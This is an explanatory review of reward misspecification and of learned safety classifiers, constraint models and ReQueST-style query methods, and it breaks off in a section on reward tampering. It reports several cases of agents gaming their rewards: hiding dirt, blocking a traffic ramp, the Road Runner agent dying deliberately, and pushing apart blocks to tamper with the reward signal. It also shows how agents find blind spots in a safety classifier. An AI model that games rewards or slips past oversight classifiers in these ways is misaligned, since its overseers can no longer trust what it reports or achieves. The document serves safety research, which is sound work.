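# Learned Safety Classifiers and Constraint Models for Correcting Misspecified Rewards Before Deployment

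## Reward misspecification and the models meant to catch it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to play games, steer robots and tune the language models behind chat assistants. The program learns only from the reward, so mistakes in the reward lead to unwanted behaviour. Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward a program trains on and what its designers want. One family of remedies adds a second learned model to recognise unsafe states, forbidden behaviour or exploited rewards. Some of these models learn from computer-generated situations that people have labelled, which avoids having to wait for real accidents to label.

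### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and a reward function returns a number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from beginning to end. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of return and value. The return of a trajectory is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its average return over the trajectories it produces, and training is a search for policies with high value.

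The true reward expresses what the designers want. A computer can rarely evaluate it. For example, checking that an office is clean and nothing got broken requires a person to look around. Designers therefore train on a proxy reward, such as a sensor reading, a hand-written formula, or the output of a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements.

A cleaning robot has been the standard example of reward misspecification for thirty years. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned that if you measure success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will carry in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. In a later version of the same textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the robot dumps the dirt it has just collected and collects it again, and the chapter recommends rewarding a clean floor instead. But the robot needs a sensor to tell whether the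 floor is clean, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated that second failure with a robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor counts a covered cell as clean. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt got a proxy score of 24.0 and a true score of 0, while the one that bins it got a proxy score of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6. The proxy scores were too close to show which policy actually cleaned.

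Proxy rewards can fail for reasons other than a bad sensor. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort these failures into three kinds, using traffic control as an example. A proxy can include the right aims but weigh them wrongly, for instance by penalizing hard acceleration too lightly. It can use a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. It can also cover too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto side streets.

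Misspecification is a gap between the reward and the intended task, and reward hacking is behaviour that exploits this gap to earn high reward without doing the task. Misspecification does not always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues imagine a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it never ranks a worse round of cleaning above a better one. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, although cleaning two rooms is better. They call such a pair of proxy and true rewards hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability alone does not establish whether the trained policy does any harm. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine deliberately misspecified proxies, and the true reward fell in five.

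### Hacking is not incompetence

In the textbook treatment, the robot that re-dumps its dirt is acting rationally given its performance measure, and a more capable robot would do it more. Its failure therefore differs from that of an agent that bumps into walls, although both score badly on the true reward.

This suggests a test, which is to make the agent more capable and check whether the true reward rises or falls. Pan and colleagues did this in simulated traffic, where the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but average commuting time also rose because the passengers on the ramp never arrived. In four of the nine cases,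 the change came suddenly at some level of capability, with little sign of it in the earlier trend. Proxy and true reward also correlated strongly in most cases, so checking the correlation first would have reassured a designer. These simulations had deliberately planted errors, so they don't show how often real rewards fail this way, but they do show that incompetence isn't the cause of this kind of failure.

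The right fix for an agent's mistakes depends on their cause. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a learned reward model. Improving the world model corrects poor planning, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

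In a related failure, goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to collect a coin in training levels. In new levels, they could still get through but no longer pursued the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must have been able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise the failure is one of capability. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal goal misgeneralization, but checking the agent's actions might. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that goal and capability failures are hard to separate in practice, because a wrong goal often lowers performance too.

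### Where a learned judgement can act

A safety classifier is a learned model that gives the probability that a state, action or transcript is unsafe or is a hack. Designers can use it in three places.

When the classifier is part of the reward, it acts as a penalty. At every training step, the designers subtract the classifier's probability, multiplied by a weight, from the proxy reward. This changes which policy scores highest, so the policy has to be trained or retrained with the penalty in place. The classifier is no longer needed after training because the policy already reflects its effect. The weakness is that an agent can still score higher by hacking the reward if the hack earns more than the penalty subtracts.

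The judgement can also be kept separate from the reward and used as a constraint. The designers track a running total of cost and set a limit on it, and training looks for the highest-reward policy that stays within the limit. This setup is called a constrained Markov decision process, and a model that learns what should count towards the total is called a constraint model. A constraint model also acts during training, by changing which policies are allowed. If the training algorithm enforces the limit, no amount of extra reward can make up for exceeding it.

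At run time, the classifier acts as a filter. It scores each action the policy proposes, and the system blocks or replaces any action that scores above a cut-off. The policy itself doesn't change, so engineers can add a filter to a finished agent just before release. However, the policy still tends towards the reward hack, so the filter has to be right every time.

Osei ran a small test of the first option in the gridworld. A network trained on the sensor alone covered dirt twice and delivered none, ending with a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 0. Osei then subtracted 2 points for each covering and for any dirt the robot still held when the episode ended. With these penalties, the new agent reached the same proxy score, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

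That is a real change, with some caveats. Working with a single layout, Osei wrote the penalty by hand after seeing the exploits, so the result shows that a correct judgement can work but not whether a learned one would be correct. The corrected agent also trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the uncorrected agent, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote those demonstrations and performance fell back towards that of the uncorrected agent, so the penalty was evidently not the only cause of the improvement. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the reported total cost is 1 with no coverings, which under the paper's cost formula means the robot finished with one unit still in its grip. It is hard to tell from one run whether this is a leftover hack or just slowness.

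Osei proves a bound for the second option. In this grid, the proxy gain exactly equals the true gain plus the cost, so capping the cost at K ensures that the true gain is at most K below the proxy gain. Osei suggests enforcing the cap by ending the episode or masking actions once the robot reaches it, which would implement a constraint using a filter's mechanism, but does not test this in the experiments.

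### The cleaning robot in numbers

The robot described earlier earns one point per unit of dirt removed. In an office with 8 units of dirt (the figures are invented), it earns 8 points by cleaning normally. If it also tips 4 units back onto the floor and collects them again, and does this three times, it earns 8 + 12 = 20. If a classifier gives each dump a probability p of being unsafe, and 10p is subtracted for each dump, the hack earns 20 − 30p, which is less than 8 only when p is greater than 0.4.

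That threshold doesn't depend on the number of dumps. Each dump adds 4 points and subtracts 10p, so at p = 0.39 the robot still gains 0.1 points each time, and its best plan is to dump all day.

A larger penalty can also deter honest pick-ups. Raising it to 100p lowers the threshold to 0.04, but if the classifier gives even honest pick-ups a probability of 0.02, each one earns 1 point and loses 2. The robot then scores highest by standing still.

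The relevant p is the one for the dumps the robot ends up choosing. Suppose the robot can dump in ten places, and the classifier gives 0.9 for nine of them and 0.2 for the one behind the sofa. The average is 0.83, well above the threshold, but dumping behind the sofa earns 20 − 6 = 14, so a well-trained robot dumps there. Average accuracy over ordinary states helps even less. If a test set of 10,000 states contains ten dumps, a classifier that misses all ten but labels every other state correctly is 99.9% accurate.

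Several recent papers make the general point that a reward can look accurate before training and still mislead once a policy is optimised against it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write that strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and constructs a case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) accounts for this problem by measuring error as the average gap between proxy and true reward over the states the policy visits.

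Clearing the threshold may not be enough either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which improves a policy in small steps, and finds that a bad output with a middling proxy reward can stall progress even when the best output scores higher. At p = 0.5 the hack earns 5, which is less than 8 but more than a half-trained robot would otherwise earn, so the robot may keep using the hack for a long time.

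The other two placements also need the classifier to be right, but they fail differently. If the sum of the classifier's probabilities is capped at 0.5 and honest work scores zero, the robot can dump behind the sofa twice but not a third time. Under the penalty, it could keep doing so indefinitely. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 lets every sofa dump through. It also passes a dump at p = 0.45, for which the penalty would have outweighed the reward.

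### Three meanings of "before deployment"

Papers that describe correcting a reward "before deployment" may mean before the policy is trained, before the developer releases it, or before its actions first affect real systems. The last sense matters most for preventing harm.

A developer can correct a reward before release and still be too late to prevent harm. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. If the robot learns in a real office, this accident happens during training. The developer might then train a classifier on footage of the accident, retrain the robot and sell a safe one, but the correction would come too late for the first office. Testing on live equipment carries the same risk. A correction after release can still be in time if the released agent affects nothing until a customer connects it to machinery,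 and the correction is made before then.

Collecting the data needed to correct a reward can itself be dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that they corrected reward hacking "before deploying the agent", but they acknowledge that the exploration used to build their simulator may visit unsafe states.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

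Most of the evidence comes from experiments, and the cleanest use simulated users. In these, the experimenter knows the true reward and can count every missed hazard, meaning an unsafe or hacking case that the model passes as acceptable. (The term "false positive" would be ambiguous, because Reddy and colleagues use it for a bad state that the model passes as good, while Pan and colleagues use it for a false alarm about a harmless policy.) Simulated users don't get tired or misread pictures, so experiments with people are needed to show whether human labels are good enough. Work on learned constraints can show whether a rule inferred from behaviour still holds when the task changes. Repairing an existing reward allows the most direct comparison, between the same agent with and without the correction. Studies of language models measure how well a detector recognises hacks in transcripts, which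 doesn't show that any hack was prevented.

Theory can establish what a learned model guarantees, but only under assumptions that someone then has to check. Records of real training runs and released systems show which reward hacks occur in practice and when people noticed them. These records omit the hacks nobody noticed, and they seldom include an otherwise identical system without the correction for comparison.

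## Experiments with simulated users: questions about imagined behaviour

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) learns a reward by asking a user to judge imagined behaviour. Reddy and colleagues released it in December 2019 and presented it at ICML in 2020. Many earlier methods for learning a reward from human feedback showed people what the agent had done. Leike and Reddy (2019) point out in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that such an agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can label it. With ReQueST, a world model generates short episodes, the user labels them, and a reward model learns from the labels before the agent starts work. To Leike and Reddy's knowledge, it was the first reward-modelling method to learn about unsafe states safely and also handle complex inputs such as images.

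Reddy and colleagues tested the method entirely in simulation, with a program standing in for the user.

### From recorded experience to a plan

ReQueST needs a way to invent plausible behaviour. The developer collects trajectories without involving the user, for instance by letting an agent act at random, and fits two models to them. One generates starting states. The other is the world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Multiplying their outputs gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

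p(τ) = p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

p(τ) is high for a trajectory that could easily happen and very low for one in which a car jumps across a field between two frames.

The reward model is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that learn the same labels from different random starting weights. Each network looks at a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows, and gives the probabilities that it is good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST averages the networks' answers to get one probability p̄ for each class. The designer assigns each class a fixed reward R, and the predicted reward is the weighted sum:

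R̂(s, a, s′) = p̄(good) · R(good) + p̄(neutral) · R(neutral) + p̄(unsafe) · R(unsafe)

The user therefore only has to choose a class, without assigning any numbers. The reward model also serves as a safety classifier, and its classification enters the reward as a penalty.

To produce a generated query, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is the acquisition function, which scores how useful the user's answer would be. The second term penalises trajectories that are unlikely under the world model, and the constant λ sets the size of that penalty. Because J and p both come from smooth functions, a computer can calculate how a small change to any imagined state or action would affect the total. It then repeatedly makes changes that raise the total until it stops rising, which is the trajectory optimization in the method's name.

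The user labels every transition in the query. ReQueST adds the labels to its data, retrains the ensemble and generates new queries from the updated model. These steps repeat until the user is satisfied with the reward model.

The agent then chooses its actions by model-predictive control. At each step it uses the world model to predict the results of many action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the beginning of it, observes what happened and plans again. Leike and Reddy prefer this to learning by trial and error because the agent can foresee an unsafe state and avoid it. Corrections to the reward model also take effect at once because the agent uses that model each time it plans, whereas a trained policy would need retraining after every change.

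### Four ways of choosing a question

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions, each of which looks for a different kind of gap in the reward model.

The uncertainty function looks for transitions on which the networks in the ensemble disagree. If network i gives the class probabilities pᵢ, and there are n networks, then

J_u(τ) = Σ (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where the outer sum runs over the transitions in τ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Networks that have seen similar labels nearby tend to agree, so a large J_u suggests that a label would teach the ensemble something.

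The second function is simply the total predicted reward:

J₊(τ) = Σ R̂(s, a, s′)

Maximising J₊ produces the behaviour that the reward model currently rates best. The user's label either confirms the model's rating or reveals a reward hack before any agent has carried it out. Because a planner also searches for high predicted reward, J₊ tends to find the overestimates that the planner would have exploited.

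The third function reverses the sign, J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ), and produces the behaviour that the reward model rates worst. This yields examples of unsafe states, which may be rare in ordinary behaviour. The ensemble learns from the user's answers where a hazard begins and ends. The answers can also correct the model where it has wrongly given a state a low reward.

The fourth function ignores the reward model and looks for trajectories unlike any in the labelled data D:

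J_n(τ) = −(1/|D|) Σ exp(−d(τ, τ′))

The sum runs over the labelled trajectories τ′, and d is the distance between two trajectories. A trajectory close to many labelled ones gets a score near −1, and one far from all of them gets a score near 0. The novelty function compensates for a weakness of the other three, which all depend on the ensemble's predictions. If every network wrongly predicts that a region is neutral, the networks agree there and the predicted reward is neither high nor low, so the other three functions don't favour trajectories in that region.

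### A wrongly rewarded landing

An invented example shows how one of these queries can change a plan. A robot in an office building has to reach its charging dock, which stands on a pale floor. All the early labels come from the area around the dock. The landing of a stairwell at the far end of the building has the same pale floor. The class rewards are +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for unsafe.

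| Move | Good | Neutral | Unsafe | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the dock | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Onto the landing, before the label | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Onto the landing, after the label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 |

Before the user labels the landing, the robot's best plan is to drive to the stairs. The J₊ query selects the same move, because the landing has the highest predicted reward in the building (0.85), and shows the user an imagined clip of the robot rolling onto it. The user marks the clip unsafe. After retraining, which happens before the robot has moved, the landing's predicted reward is −0.70 and the best plan leads to the dock.

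The uncertainty function would have missed this. Suppose the ensemble has two networks, and both give the landing the probabilities in the table, so their disagreement there is zero. For some corridor, one network gives 0.9 for good and 0.1 for neutral, and the other gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each label, and each network's divergence from that average is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The uncertainty query is therefore about the corridor rather than the landing.

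A single label is enough here only if the networks generalise from the landing to the area around it. If the top step has a predicted reward of 0.82 and the new label doesn't lower it, the robot will plan to go there instead. The next J₊ query should then show the user the top step. J₊ queries stop revealing a danger once the user also approves of the behaviour that the model rates highest.

### Realistic queries and informative ones

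The search can also go wrong by finding trajectories that could never occur. With λ at zero, it might place the robot inside a wall if the reward model assigns that a high reward. The user would then waste a label on an impossible situation, or be unable to tell what the picture showed.

Raising λ prevents this, but it can also keep ReQueST from querying the user about real hazards. Suppose the world model gives the move onto the dock a probability of 0.1 and the move onto the landing a probability of 0.001, because the recorded robots seldom went near the stairs. At λ = 0.02, the dock scores 0.80 − 0.046 = 0.754 and the landing scores 0.85 − 0.138 = 0.712. ReQueST now queries the user about the dock, and the user confirms that docks are good. But the deployed robot would still drive to the stairs, because its planner doesn't penalize places for being rare in the recordings.

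Reddy, Dragan and colleagues' project page has clips from both settings in Car Racing, a simple video game in which a car drives around a track surrounded by grass. With realistic queries, the car follows the road through a turn in the high-reward clip and leaves the road as fast as it can in the low-reward clip. In the uncertainty clip, it slows down at the road's edge, where a label is most useful for determining how far the safe area extends. In the novelty clip, it stands still. With informative queries, most clips look less realistic but show much the same behaviour. The exception is the novelty clip, in which the car now drives towards the white void beyond the edge of the map.

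These clips come from a fully trained reward model, so the good driving in the high-reward clip is a small piece of evidence in the model's favour. A developer could have obtained it before deployment. The evidence is limited because the search that produced the clip climbs from its starting point and may settle on good driving even if a hack with higher reward exists elsewhere.

Reddy and colleagues tried a range of values of λ and found that the best value varied by domain. They set it to zero in their 2D navigation task, which did no harm because each query was a single transition and the agent could really be at any point in the square. With images, by contrast, most random combinations of pixels don't depict anything.

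The sweep gives a developer limited guidance on choosing λ. Reddy and colleagues could pick the best value because they could measure each resulting agent's true reward in the test environment. A developer who could do that before deployment would have little need for a reward model. The simulated user also answers every query, however blurred or implausible the picture, so the values of λ that worked best with it may be too low for people.

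### The test domains

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains. In one, the agent had to classify images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Classifying digits poses no safety risk, so this domain tests only how well a learned reward carries over to new images.

The second domain was a navigation task on a square, in which the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap region. The agent started in the lower left corner, (0, 0), in training and in the upper right corner, (1, 1), in testing. The goal was towards the lower left and the trap towards the upper right, so the agent could reach the goal in training without going near the trap, but in testing it started close to the trap.

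The third domain was Car Racing, where the agent had to visit as many patches of road as possible and stay off the grass. The states were images. A network called a variational autoencoder compressed each image into a short list of numbers and could turn such a list back into an image. An LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, predicted how those numbers would change as the car drove.

In all three, the reward model learned in one environment and the agent used it in another with the same dynamics but different starting states. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with baselines adapted from earlier work. In one, the user labelled random trajectories. In another, an agent pursued the current predicted reward in the training environment, and the user labelled what it did. They ran each experiment three times, changing only the random seed.

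### What the agents did

In the navigation task, the ReQueST reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe. Its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained with the baselines failed 75% of the time. Leike and Reddy also published maps of the predicted rewards. The ReQueST map had a clear region of low reward around the trap, which the baseline map lacked. The baselines also got the shape of the goal region wrong.

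In Leike and Reddy's graphs, the agent with a crash rate close to zero had a success rate that moved between about 0.6 and 0.8. Between a fifth and two fifths of its attempts must therefore have ended with the agent in neither region. This is much better than falling into the trap, but part of the safety may have come from excessive caution.

The same graphs show that the ReQueST agent's crash rate was about 0.9 when the user had answered few queries, and fell steeply as the user answered more. A user who released the agent early would have got one as dangerous as any baseline. Leike and Reddy leave the decision to stop to the user, but the simulated user did not have to make it. Reddy and colleagues knew that the reward model was good enough because they ran agents in the test environment and counted the crashes.

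In Car Racing, the ReQueST agent's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed under 1,000. Leike and Reddy describe the agent as significantly better at reaching new road and avoiding grass. The total reward doesn't show how much of the gain came from each, because a car that covers a lot of road quickly might make up for occasionally driving onto the grass.

The navigation result shows that ReQueST can find a hazard of this kind, and that it did so far more reliably than the baselines. But the experiment used only three seeds, which is few for a claim about safety and only loosely limits how often the method would fail. If one training run in three produced a reward model that missed the trap, three runs would still show no failures about 30% of the time. The trap was also a single large region in two dimensions, and how likely a set of queries is to miss a rare hazard is a question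 for theory.

### How much the design of the tasks mattered

Leike and Reddy acknowledge that they introduced the shift in starting states on purpose. They explain that a baseline agent finds the goal immediately and has no reason to explore further, so it collects no labels from the trap's corner. The comparison was therefore bound to favour a method that can generate imagined behaviour in that corner.

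Reddy and colleagues also ran the comparison without the shift, and ReQueST then had no advantage. When an agent will meet the same states in use as in training, labels on its real behaviour are about as informative as labels on imagined behaviour. Using imagined behaviour still makes training safer, because the baseline agent learns about hazards in the training environment by running into them. A score on the finished agent doesn't capture this benefit.

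This needn't count against the method, because real deployments often put agents in situations that training didn't cover. But it means ReQueST's benefit was shown only for hazards that existed in training, that the agent had no reason to visit there, and that the world model could still depict. Depicting them was easy in the navigation task because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics model by hand, so the queries could place the agent anywhere in the square and the predicted movement was always right. Their cleanest safety result therefore doesn't test whether a learned world model can depict a hazard correctly. Car Racing does test a learned model, but with a coarser measure of safety.

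An outside group later found tasks on which ReQueST did badly. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) used ReQueST as a baseline for their own method, GEM. Their agents watched one demonstration of somebody arranging shapes in a 2D physics simulation and then had to achieve the same arrangement from a different starting layout. If the demonstrator puts a triangle between a circle and a square, the aim might be to have the triangle left of the square, close to the circle, or both. A simulated user could settle this by judging whether other arrangements were acceptable. Agents earned 1 point for success and lost 0.02 points for each unit of distance they moved objects.

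ReQueST failed to learn a reward that worked in the new layout on any of the eight tasks, over three seeds. GEM succeeded on all eight. It represents the goal as a graph of the relationships that matter between pairs of objects, and each of its queries tests a proposed change to that graph. GEM searches for an arrangement that scores high under the changed graph's reward and low under the current one, so the user's answer determines which graph to keep. It can also generate extra data from an answer. If a relationship doesn't depend on direction, for example, GEM can rotate the pair of objects in an approved arrangement and add every rotated version to its data. The ranking was the same on a ninth task, in which three human labellers each answered 30 queries per method.

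Netanyahu and colleagues had to adapt ReQueST to their setting, and they gave it the same kind of graph-based reward and the same starting demonstration. The tasks contained no unsafe states, so the result is not direct evidence about detecting hazards, but it shows that well-chosen questions may not be enough. When several objects can each be anywhere, 30 answers cover a tiny part of the possible arrangements. A reward model has to generalise from those answers to the rest, which it hardly has to do in a square with one trap.

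### Which of the four functions did the work

Reddy and colleagues also removed the acquisition functions to see how much each contributed. They found that the usefulness of each depended on the domain and on how many labels the user had already given. The dependence on labels is to be expected, because early in training the model has almost no basis for predicting which behaviour earns high reward. Queries for high predicted reward become useful once the model makes confident predictions that might be wrong.

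In 2D navigation, removing J₊ did no harm. This does not fit well with Reddy and colleagues' explanation of how the method prevents hacking, since J₊ is the function meant to find wrongly rewarded behaviour. The result is probably due to the small size of the square. Queries about uncertain, novel or apparently bad positions would together reach the trap and the surroundings of the goal, and once labels cover the whole square, J₊ has no wrongly rewarded region left to find. A domain too large to cover this way would be a better test of J₊, because its search for high predicted reward might be the only one that reaches the place the planner would go.

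### Whether it corrects reward hacking before deployment

Reddy and colleagues write in the published abstract that ReQueST "corrects reward hacking before deploying the agent". The order of events in their experiments supports the claim about timing. The user labelled imagined behaviour and the reward model learned from the labels before an agent acted on that reward in the test environment. In the navigation task, the finished agent had no accidents to learn from.

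Whether the experiments show a reduction in reward hacking depends on what counts as reward hacking. Reddy and colleagues measured how often the reward model classified a bad state as good, and found that ReQueST made fewer such errors than the baselines. A planner can exploit these errors, so fewer of them should mean less hacking. But the experiments didn't start with a designer's flawed reward, observe an agent exploiting it and then remove the exploit. Instead, ReQueST corrected errors that its own reward model had made earlier, when it had few labels. This is easier than finding a mistake in a reward that its designer believes is right.

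The labels also made the task easier. Reddy and colleagues note in the documentation for their code, *ReQueST* (2019), that a synthetic oracle, a program that computes the correct label, answered every query in place of a human. Section 1's cleaning robot hides dirt under a rug. A person who watched a clip that began after the dirt was hidden might well label the clean-looking room as good, and ReQueST would then learn to reward the hack with more confidence than before. An oracle with access to the true reward would label the clip correctly every time, so these experiments can't detect that kind of failure.

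Collecting data for the world model can also expose the agent to unsafe states. Leike and Reddy say that ReQueST learns about unsafe states without visiting them, which holds in the navigation task because the handwritten dynamics model needed no exploration. In Car Racing, however, the world model learned from random driving, and a car that steers at random soon ends up on the grass. The car had to go through those moments even though the user didn't have to label them. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, who later rebuilt ReQueST with human labellers, call this exploration potentially unsafe in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022).

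Reddy and colleagues reply that the developer needs to do the random exploration only once. A world model describes how things move but not what anyone wants, so the same model can serve many later tasks with different rewards. Suppose that random exploration damages a robot five times, and that training by trial and error on real equipment would damage it twice for each new task. Over 50 tasks, trial and error would damage the robot 100 times, and ReQueST would damage it five times.

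That is a good argument when accidents do little harm and the tasks share one environment. It is much weaker when a single accident is unacceptable, as with a car on a public road, because spreading one death over 50 tasks doesn't make it tolerable. It also fails if a later task takes the robot somewhere the exploration never went, since the developer then has to explore again. Leike and Reddy mention safe expert demonstrations as another source of data that would avoid the accidents. The world model would then have to depict hazards that appear in none of its recordings, and Reddy and colleagues did not test whether it could.

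## Experiments with people as labellers

Experiments with human labellers, unlike ReQueST's experiments with simulated users, can show how many hours of labelling these methods need and how many wrong labels they can tolerate.

### A classifier that takes over from a human overseer

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the earliest of these experiments, used real game play instead of generated queries. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a safety classifier to imitate the person's decisions. The classifier then replaced the person and filtered the agent's actions for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

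Saunders and colleagues picked an event in each Atari game to count as a catastrophe, since nothing in the games is a real one. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes per game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
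| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The Road Runner agent still died about once every 10,000 frames. It had an incentive to die, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of Level 1, where it scored more than on Level 2. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, going along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier classified these deaths as acceptable, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

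Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A small amount of labelling error had therefore caused most of the deaths, and nobody noticed it until the agent had exploited it.

Saunders and colleagues also tested a penalty without a filter. These agents kept causing catastrophes, although in Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen stopped encountering the penalty, and further training gradually erased what it had learned. The catastrophes stopped only when the researchers froze the network and removed the randomness from its choices. A penalty that works at one point in training may therefore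 no longer work by the end.

The time a human must spend labelling is the seconds needed per observation, multiplied by the observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. There were as few as 166 observations per catastrophe only because an untrained agent causes catastrophes often. An agent that already mostly avoided them would produce one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, would take at least a year of watching. They suggest reducing this time by seeking out catastrophes on purpose, which generated queries can do without causing any.

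### ReQueST with human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues rebuilt ReQueST with people supplying all the data. Their agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open and the third is behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off. In the dangerous-blocks version, it must not touch two red blocks. Each version comes in three sizes, and the smaller arenas are harder because the hazards are closer to the apples.

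Twenty contractors spent eight hours each in the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but stay safe, rather than explore at random. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 trajectories, from which the world model learned to predict what the agent would see next.

The contractors also gave a richer form of feedback than the labels good, neutral and unsafe. They watched a 50-frame clip and drew a curve, called a reward sketch, showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it got too close to a hazard. Labelling took two rounds:

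- In the first round, one contractor sketched 500 clips of random behaviour in eight hours.
- In the second, one contractor sketched 200 clips in two hours. Half of these maximised the reward predicted by the first model and half minimised it.

Rahtz and colleagues report a total of 10 person-hours, but they also say each sketch took about 90 seconds, which would make the total 17.5 hours. Either way, sketching took far less time than exploration. Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches, so more labels of the same kind would have helped little.

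Switching to ReQueST's original three labels made the agent perform much worse, and it could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch is informative even when the agent never reaches the apple, because its curve rises as the agent gets closer.

### Falls from the cliff

Rahtz and colleagues compared their ReQueST agent with a standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true reward, 1 point for each apple and −1 for a fall. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate about two apples, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls. An agent moving at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes, so the ReQueST agent's safety wasn't due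 to an easy task.

All the falls during ReQueST's training were by contractors collecting data for the world model. The finished agent seldom fell. Rahtz and colleagues say they made little effort to prevent the contractors' mistakes and that incentives to be careful could bring the number close to zero. That is plausible in a game where a fall does no harm. People would be more careful on a real cliff, but each remaining mistake would injure someone.

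Rahtz and colleagues also tested whether a world model could learn about accidents from safe demonstrations alone, a question the original ReQueST experiments had left open. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, including the contractors' falls, then trained a new world model and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before.

It worked because the edge is visible before the agent reaches it. The contractors marked the approach to the edge as bad, so the world model never had to depict a fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some hazards have no visible lead-up. A porcelain cup held by a robot above a stone floor is safe until the grip opens, and recordings of careful handling show no intermediate state between a held cup and a broken one. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead and hoping that the model generalises.

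### Tampering with the reward channel

The dangerous-blocks arena tests whether an agent interferes with the mechanism that reports its reward. An agent trained in the standard way is told its reward through the distance between the arena's two red blocks. Blocks one metre apart mean a reward of 0, and each extra metre adds 1. An agent that pushes the blocks apart therefore receives a high reward without eating anything.

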